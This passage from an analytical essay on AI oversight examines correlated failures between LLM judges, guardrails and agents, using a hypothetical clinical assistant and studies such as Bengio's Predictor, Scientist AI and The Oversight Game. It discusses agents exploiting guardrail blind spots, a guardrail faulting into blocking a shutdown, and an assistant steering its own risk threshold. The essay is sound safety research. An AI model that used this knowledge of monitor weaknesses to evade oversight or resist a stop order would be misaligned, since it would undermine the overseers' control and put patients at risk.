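Four judges were therefore equivalent to less than two independent checks. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. Yang also tried a judge from a third company and kept more careful records of which model had answered. Pairing this judge with each of the others gave the equivalent of only 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers.

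Yang found no sign that the text rules and the judges failed together, but tests designed to establish their independence did not do so. On a set of risky commands from another research team, where every check missed most cases, the failures of the rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. No one in the study was adapting actions to get past the checks.

A check can also be independent and still perform poorly. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 harmful actions from areas they were not written for, such as cloud computing. Adding rules for cloud systems cut their overall miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the actions that had previously got past any group of three judges. A clinic could likewise improve its guardrail without becoming safer, if the improvement covered only orders that the assistant already dropped.

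The table counts an action as missed if the judge only referred it to a human, which matters for an agent whose main safety behaviour is asking. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions when Yang counted referrals as catches, and 9.8% when he counted them as misses. In the clinic, suppose the assistant drops 35% of harmful orders, asks the doctor about 60% and fails on 5%. If the doctor approves one in ten of the orders it asks about, 11% get past both of them. If she approves them because she doesn't know about an interaction that is also missing from the guardrail's data, the guardrail will miss the same orders.

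Yang could not determine how much of the overlap between judges came from hard cases. His estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted referrals. The remaining overlap may reflect a poor measure of difficulty rather than a flaw common to the judges.

### A comparison that includes Scientist AI

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask more broadly whether the same conditions would defeat several alignment techniques. They compare seven techniques against seven failure modes, using argument instead of experiments. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in one in ten if they always failed together.

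Their entries for Scientist AI, the proposal behind the Bayesian guardrail, are as follows.

| Condition | Does it defeat Scientist AI? |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or lost performance | Yes |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Unclear in the table, but yes in the text |
| AI systems collude | Unclear |
| AI systems pretend early in training to share human goals | No |
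| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | No |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | No |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | No |

The "no" entries hold only if the proposal produces a system without goals. Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. Two techniques could also share several entries in the table yet rarely fail on the same action.

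Assistance games are not among the seven techniques in the table, so it doesn't show how well the two designs complement each other, and adding a row for them would be partly guesswork. Tasks that are hard to check would probably be a weakness for an assistance-game agent, because deference helps only if the person can recognise a bad proposal. According to Dung and Mai, Scientist AI avoids that problem, which favours combining the two. A sudden jump in capability could hurt both, since an assistant that knows far more than its user has less reason to defer. Cost could also hurt both, because a clinic that refused to pay for one slow, cautious system would be unlikely to pay for two.

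### What carries over to an agent and a guardrail

None of these studies tested an agent with a distribution over θ together with a guardrail that considers many theories. Their results are still a reason not to multiply the two layers' miss rates until someone has tested the pair, but they don't provide another estimate of the combined miss rate.

With miss rates of 5% and 2%, a pair of layers that behaved like the two language-model judges in Yang's results would let through about 0.7% to 1.5% of harmful orders, compared with about 0.07% to 0.16% for a pair that behaved like text rules and a judge. If the agent and the guardrail are two prompts to the same model, the higher range seems more likely. A guardrail that calculates risks from its own clinical data might come closer to the lower range, though no published measurement confirms this.

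Ghanem's *coincident-failure ratio* compares how often a checker misses the builder's own mistakes with how often it misses mistakes from an independent source. The clinic could estimate this ratio by testing its guardrail on harmful orders that the assistant had failed to drop or ask about, and on harmful orders that pharmacists had written. In the example with the common fault, the guardrail would miss about 21% of the assistant's failures, compared with 2% of harmful orders in general. Fifty orders from the assistant would probably be enough to detect a gap that large.

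Showing that two layers are nearly independent is much harder. About 290 representative harmful orders without a joint miss would show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1.04%, but showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence. A clinic might manage 3,000 test orders, but a system that could cause a catastrophe would need a far lower joint miss rate, and its developers could claim one only by assuming independence.

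### Making the failures less alike

A clinic could give each layer its own data, for example by teaching the assistant from doctors' decisions and the guardrail from hospital admissions. This directly addresses faulty records and shared evidence about people, but it leaves each layer with less data to learn from. Suppose the split raises one layer's miss rate from 5% to 7% and the other's from 2% to 3%. If the common fault falls from 1% to 0.2% of cases, the joint miss rate drops from 1.04% to 0.39%. If the common fault falls only to 0.9%, the joint miss rate barely improves, to 1.03%.

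Having less data mainly makes a guardrail more restrictive if it uses the highest estimate in its credible set. In the earlier example, it vetoed the antibiotic after eight patients and allowed it after twenty. Using separate data may therefore lead to more unnecessary vetoes rather than more injuries, provided the credible set contains the true theory.

Using different model families is easier, but Yang's results give little reason to expect that it would help much. Ghanem also cites research by Goel and colleagues, which found that language models' errors become more alike as the models improve. A different kind of check, such as a fixed table of known drug interactions, looks more promising. If the table missed half of all harmful orders, independently of the other checks, adding it would cut the joint miss rate from 1.04% to 0.52%. Someone would have to keep the table up to date, and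 it would miss any interaction that no one had entered.

The clinic could also define harm physically, as events such as death or serious bleeding, so that mistakes about θ do not change H. This seems the most useful step for an agent that learns what people want, but a simple definition can be crude. In the example from Richens and colleagues, 20% of patients die after either treatment. A guardrail that counted every death as harm and set C at 5% would veto both treatments, although half of the patients would die without treatment. Richens and colleagues also prove that systems whose objectives depend only on what happens, not on what would have happened otherwise, will choose needlessly harmful policies after some changes in their environment.

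A compromise is to keep the comparison with a default action but replace the patient's inferred utility with a fixed physical measure, such as survival. The guardrail would then put the harm at 0% for one treatment and 10% for the other without using θ, but it would need a causal model of how each treatment works. Survival rates of 80% with treatment and 50% without it are compatible with any harm between 0% and 20%, because the rates alone are not enough to determine whether the patients who died would have lived untreated. A pessimistic guardrail with only those rates would assume 20% harm from each treatment and veto both.

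## Which component the system ends up trusting

Layers that learn from separate data are less likely to fail together, but they disagree more often. With the earlier miss rates of 5% and 2%, the assistant and its guardrail would disagree on 6.8% of harmful orders if their failures were independent, compared with 4.9% under the common fault. The human can also disagree with either of them. The clinic needs a rule for settling these conflicts, and that rule determines whose mistake alone can injure a patient.

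### Three disagreements at the clinic

Suppose a doctor approves an antibiotic for a patient on a blood thinner, but the guardrail vetoes it because one credible theory gives a 40% chance of serious bleeding. If the guardrail has the final say, a false alarm leaves the infection untreated. If the doctor has the final say and doesn't know the drugs interact, the patient could have a serious bleed. If both have to approve, a dangerous drug gets through only when both are wrong, but either can block a drug the patient needs.

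In another case, the assistant is halfway through moving a patient from one drug to another when the head nurse orders it to stop. The guardrail predicts that stopping would harm the patient, who would be left with neither drug. The assistant would keep running if the guardrail could override the nurse, or if both had to approve the stop. Under either rule, a fault in the guardrail would be enough to disable the off switch.

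The assistant may also want to ask the doctor a question at a bad time, such as when she is treating an emergency. If the guardrail can block questions, a single overestimate of the risk can exclude her from a decision she would have got right. But if every question goes through, the assistant's poor judgement alone can interrupt her at the wrong moment. Asking her whether to interrupt would itself interrupt her, but she can decide in advance which questions to allow during an emergency.

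| Disagreement | Guardrail decides | Human decides | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves a drug, guardrail vetoes it | Guardrail's error is enough | Doctor's error is enough | Either's error is enough to withhold a needed drug; releasing a dangerous one takes both |
| Nurse orders a stop, guardrail predicts harm from stopping | Guardrail's error is enough | Nurse's error is enough | Guardrail's error is enough to prevent the stop |
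| Assistant wants to ask, guardrail finds asking risky | Guardrail's error is enough | Assistant's error is enough if the doctor accepts all questions | An error in the guardrail or in the doctor's advance rule is enough to block the question |

Whether it is safest to require both the doctor and the guardrail to approve a drug depends on how dangerous it is to withhold one. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 orders are dangerous and patients need the other 990. The doctor approves 10% of the dangerous orders and refuses 5% of the needed ones. The guardrail approves 2% of the dangerous orders and refuses 15% of the needed ones. Their errors are independent, and every dangerous order that gets through injures someone.

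| Who decides | Dangerous orders released | Needed orders blocked | Injuries if 1 in 1,000 blocked orders causes one | Injuries if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | 0.2 | 149 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| Doctor | 1.0 | 50 | 1.05 | 1.5 |
| Both must approve | 0.02 | 191 | 0.21 | 1.9 |

Requiring both approvals causes the fewest injuries when withholding an answer is nearly safe, and the most otherwise. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a guardrail that compares releasing an answer with withholding it. They assume withholding is the cautious choice, and say the threshold needs a separate analysis wherever withholding carries its own risk.

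The three disagreements probably need more than one rule. A binding veto suits drugs that can safely wait an hour for a second opinion. A stop order should bypass the guardrail because, as Carey argued, a shutdown button is for when other assurances have failed. The guardrail could still warn the nurse and suggest a safer way to stop, such as restoring the old prescription first.

### Letting the agent decide when to ask

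A designer could let the agent and the human learn when to involve each other instead of fixing a rule. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) put a simple interface around a pretrained agent without changing the agent. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can correct or stop an action only if the AI asks and she oversees at the same step. Overman and Bayati chose this restriction to study what leads an agent to defer when no one can force it to.

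The game extends the off-switch game to many steps, but without a distribution over θ. The AI instead learns from rewards when to ask. The main theorem is about *Markov potential games*, in which a single function changes by the same amount as either player's expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. In such a game, if the human gains nothing from simply being asked, then any switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI cannot hurt her.

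The easiest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, and the result then follows almost immediately. If each player's reward can differ from a shared one by up to κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.01, she can lose up to 4, which is forty times the penalty for asking a question in the first experiment.

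That experiment used a grid with lava on the agent's usual route. The simulated human could recognise dangerous moves but did not know the way to the goal, so she replaced each dangerous move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15% to zero during training, and by the end each player intervened at about 28% of steps.

In a second experiment, two language models played the AI and the human in tasks that involved tools such as email and smart locks. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4% of the time and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. If the choices at risky steps are independent, a task with three such steps would include at least one unchecked step about 2.4% of the time.

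The players learned where oversight was worthwhile. But Overman and Bayati designed the second set of tasks so that a risky step was always safe when the AI asked and the human oversaw it. In a clinic, this would assume that the human never misses a drug interaction. The players also learned by causing violations in simulation, which a clinic could not allow with patients. Finally, the reward requires someone to specify which actions are unsafe, and omitting one can cause harm.

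Here, a mistake by either player at a risky step is enough to leave an action unchecked. A guardrail could check the actions the AI takes without asking, but it could also make the AI ask less, as the off-switch calculation showed.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

Engineers often have to use a component that they cannot fully verify. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a solution called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. Decision logic monitors the machine and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could not recover.

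Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the older, better-understood control laws of the 747. Another is a sorting program that tries a fast, unverified method first and falls back on a slow, verified one if the result is out of order. This works because checking a list's order is much easier than sorting it, though the program also has to stop the fast method from altering the items.

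The system can tolerate a failure of the complex controller without an accident, but not a failure of the simple controller or the decision logic. The engineers' model of the machine also has to be right about which states are recoverable. At the clinic, the simple controller could be the program mentioned earlier that dispenses only a few well-understood drugs. Suppose a patient is safe for 12 hours after her last dose and the program needs four hours to obtain her old drug. The decision logic then has to switch to the program within eight hours of that dose. If it switches later, the drug will arrive too late even if the program works as designed.

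### When multiplying probabilities is justified

Multiplying two layers' miss rates is unsafe because the same hard cases can defeat both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, consider a system with two channels, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Channel A fails on a share p_A of demands. Channel B is so simple that it may have no relevant faults, and p_B is the probability that it has at least one. They found that designers can multiply p_A by p_B, instead of multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

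If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst possibility is that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails on a demand is therefore at most

p_A × p_B.

Whether B is perfect depends only on its design, so it does not vary between easy and hard demands. Suppose the clinic's assistant fails on 5% of harmful orders, and an independent reviewer estimates a 10% probability that a small backup checker has any relevant fault. At most 0.5% of harmful orders would then get past both.

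The bound assumes that p_A and p_B are known. In practice, the reviewer is uncertain about both, and a single mistake, such as misreading the specification that both channels follow, may affect both estimates. Littlewood and Rushby account for this with a third number, the probability of a problem that undermines both estimates. If that probability is 1%, the bound rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. They also analyse backups that act when they should not, which matters for a clinic whose checker blocks drugs that patients need.

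### A guardrail as capable as the agent

Bengio's 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he repeated that an agent could defeat a less intelligent monitor. But he expected the guardrail to need less computing power than the agent, because it specialises in predicting harm. He also agreed with the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, that a less intelligent monitor could be useful if people had built it very differently.

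A large neural network that judges any action under theories written in natural language will almost certainly have some faults. If p_B is close to 1, the bound is p_A, or 5% at the clinic, the same as with no guardrail. The guardrail may still be very useful. If it missed only 0.1% of harmful orders, no more than 0.1% could get past both layers. But the clinic would have to establish that rate by testing, because it could not argue from the design that the guardrail probably never fails.

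The 2024 harm bound does not clearly provide such an argument. Given realizability and an exact calculation, it holds for every action at all times with a probability of, say, 95%, which resembles a p_B of 5%. But a practical guardrail has to approximate the calculation. The misleading data that make the bound fail could also mislead the agent, so multiplying that 5% by the agent's failure rate may not be valid. Even when the bound holds, the guardrail allows actions with a risk of up to C.

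Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, compare their design to proof systems, where a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful, untrusted prover. Their system has a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator that judges them. A proof is often easier to check than to find, but predicting whether a drug will injure a patient may be as hard as choosing the drug, which weakens the comparison. The estimator is also limited differently from Sha's simple controller. It has few ways to act and is supposed to have no goals, but it is meant to be highly intelligent.

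A clinic could add a small verified program that enforces maximum doses and blocks a short list of drug combinations. The argument from possible perfection would then apply to those dangers, but the clinic would need another reason to trust the guardrail against others.

### The case for trusting the Predictor

Bengio and colleagues give such a reason in their 2026 paper. They argue that a Predictor can be very capable without being likely to deceive anyone, provided that neither its data nor its training pushes it towards a goal.

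The argument starts with *contextualised* data. Suppose a manufacturer's leaflet claims that the antibiotic is safe with blood thinners. A language model trained on the leaflet would learn to write similar sentences. The Predictor's data would instead record that the manufacturer made this claim, with the date and source. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. To explain why the manufacturer made the claim, the system has to consider whether it is true and whether there are other explanations, such as the manufacturer's wish to sell the drug. The clinic can then ask how likely the drugs are to interact, instead of what a manufacturer would say about them.

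Training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, which means that what happens when people use a Predictor's answers never affects its score. The score depends only on how closely the Predictor matches the posterior for a fixed set of past data. So the clinic could not keep whichever version of the guardrail led to the fewest complaints, or even the fewest injuries. It could add the injury records to the data for the next version, but only as evidence about the world.

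Bengio and colleagues express part of this as a symmetry. In one example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects the odds. A Predictor with the required symmetry could not steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 would come with a mirror-image pull towards −5. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image.

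Their main theorem estimates how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor anyway. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with always withholding answers. At any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ E × R.

R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by training error. E is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. At any stage of training, the dangerous share of every group is at most E × R, so the overall share is too. If R is one in a billion and E is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

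Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny for harms that require many coordinated mistakes. One example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 safety-critical messages each. To allow this, the guardrail would have to underestimate the danger 10,000 times. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share that made them all would be 10^−20,000.

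This figure is meant only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. One shared fault, such as a consistent misreading of "harm", could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had that fault, R would be at least about one in a million. An appendix to the paper acknowledges a similar problem, that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if their errors barely affect the training error.

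They expect E to be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, though accidental correlations could still favour them. Nobody can calculate E or R directly for a real system. Researchers could search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training errors. If they found many, R could not be small, but finding none would not prove that R is small.

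### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not cover the main clinic example, because releasing the antibiotic requires only one underestimate, not thousands of coordinated ones. The guarantee excludes honest mistakes. It also excludes deliberate misuse, according to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads. The theorem therefore gives the clinic some reason to believe that its guardrail will not work against it, but little information about how often the guardrail will be wrong.

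Several assumptions also affect whether a clinic could use the result. One is that nobody chooses the data or the prior to steer the Predictor towards a harmful outcome. A guardrail that used the exact posterior would have to be safe over the whole period of use, not just for each decision. The guarantee also requires training from scratch. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio says that adapting an existing language model might work in practice but would lose the guarantee.

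In their paper, Bengio and colleagues answer the objection that a system trained to predict well might try to make the world more predictable. In the interview, Bengio gives the extreme example of an AI that gets humans to kill each other because an empty world is easier to forecast. He and his colleagues reply that such a motive comes from rewarding future accuracy, while the Predictor trains only on past data. This is a good answer as long as nobody later selects versions of the Predictor by how well their forecasts turned out.

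A harder objection is that the network might contain beliefs that it never expresses. The Predictor explains its estimates in readable statements, and training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. Bengio and colleagues accept that beliefs the system cannot put into words could remain hidden, but argue that these would be dangerous only if they led to coordinated errors. The argument therefore depends again on the size of R and E.

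A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. If the guardrail reports a 40% risk of bleeding, the doctor may order extra monitoring, which lowers the risk. The Predictor is supposed to handle this by estimating what would happen if it gave each possible answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that making these estimates accurate is still an open problem.

### An agent made from the Predictor

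Bengio wants to turn the Predictor into an agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choosing actions based on those estimates. The guardrail would use the same neural network to estimate the probability of harm. Bengio says the mathematics behind the Predictor can provide similar guarantees for this agent. The 2026 paper does not prove this, and the LawZero release describes such agents as current research.

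The system would still have two decision rules. Suppose one order has a 90% chance of curing the patient without injury and a 6% chance of harm, while another has an 80% chance of curing her and a 1% chance of harm. The agent would prefer the first, but a guardrail with C at 5% would veto it and allow the second. The veto is useful because it enforces a firm limit on the risk of harm, which the agent would exceed for a better chance of a cure.

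But both rules would rely on the same estimates. If the network has not learned that the antibiotic and the blood thinner interact, it will estimate a high chance that the order succeeds and a low chance that it causes harm. The more consistent the network is, the more closely the two errors will match. In Yang's terms, two checks that always miss the same harmful actions are equivalent to one check.

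Bengio has a serious argument for accepting this. An agent trained separately may learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. In the earlier example, a 5% miss rate gave ten harmful plans a 40% chance that at least one would pass. Training both parts together lets developers keep the agent away from actions whose risks the guardrail cannot estimate reliably. If the guardrail recognised that its estimates were unreliable for nine tenths of the harmful plans it would otherwise miss, and rejected those plans, the miss rate would fall to 0.5% and the chance of at least one passing to about 5%. The remaining misses would be plans that the guardrail wrongly rated safe with high confidence, and the agent would make the same mistakes.

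Using one network therefore makes the agent less likely to exploit the guardrail, but the clinic loses an independent check. I would count this as one layer with two decision rules, unless something outside the network also checks the agent's actions. If the agent also queried the network about what the clinic wants, its estimate of θ would depend on that network too.

### The people and records behind the guardrail

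A guardrail that judges actions correctly from its data still depends on whoever prepares the data. Suppose a strong drug interaction has a 40% probability before the system considers the manufacturer's leaflet, which calls the combination safe. The manufacturer would say this 90% of the time if the combination were safe and 30% of the time if it were not. If whoever prepares the data records the leaflet as a claim, the probability of an interaction falls to about 18%. If an interaction would bring a 40% chance of serious bleeding, the overall risk is about 7%, so the guardrail vetoes the drug.

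If the software that prepares the data records the leaflet's statement as a fact, the probability of an interaction falls to zero, and Bayes' rule cannot raise it no matter how many patients bleed. To reduce this risk, Bengio and colleagues want the software to treat most sources as claims by default, with further checks for suspicious records. The software that sorts claims from facts is therefore a trusted component, even though it doesn't evaluate patients or prescriptions.

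The system also has to trust the definition of harm. The guardrail can allow for several readings of an ambiguous definition, but it cannot fill in what the definition leaves out. If the definition covers only bleeding, the guardrail will not stop an order because it might damage the patient's kidneys. Uncertainty about θ adds protection here that a better Predictor cannot, because the assistant could still avoid the order if it knows about the danger and thinks the clinic might care. This works only if the assistant did not learn what the clinic wants from the same incomplete records.

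People also choose C. In the interview, Bengio describes this as a normative choice for society. At the clinic, a pharmacist might set the threshold and write the definition in advance, with time to consult colleagues and test them on old cases. A doctor who answers the assistant's question at 2 a.m. has less time but can see the patient. When the clinic decides whether the guardrail or the doctor has the final say, it is partly choosing between the pharmacist's judgement and the doctor's.

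The assistant may be able to influence both. It might accurately report that vetoes are delaying treatment and suggest raising C to 10%. The guardrail's check of that proposal is unreliable if it uses the same definition and data that may be at fault. The clinic should therefore require approval from someone who does not rely on the assistant for information about the delays or the injuries.
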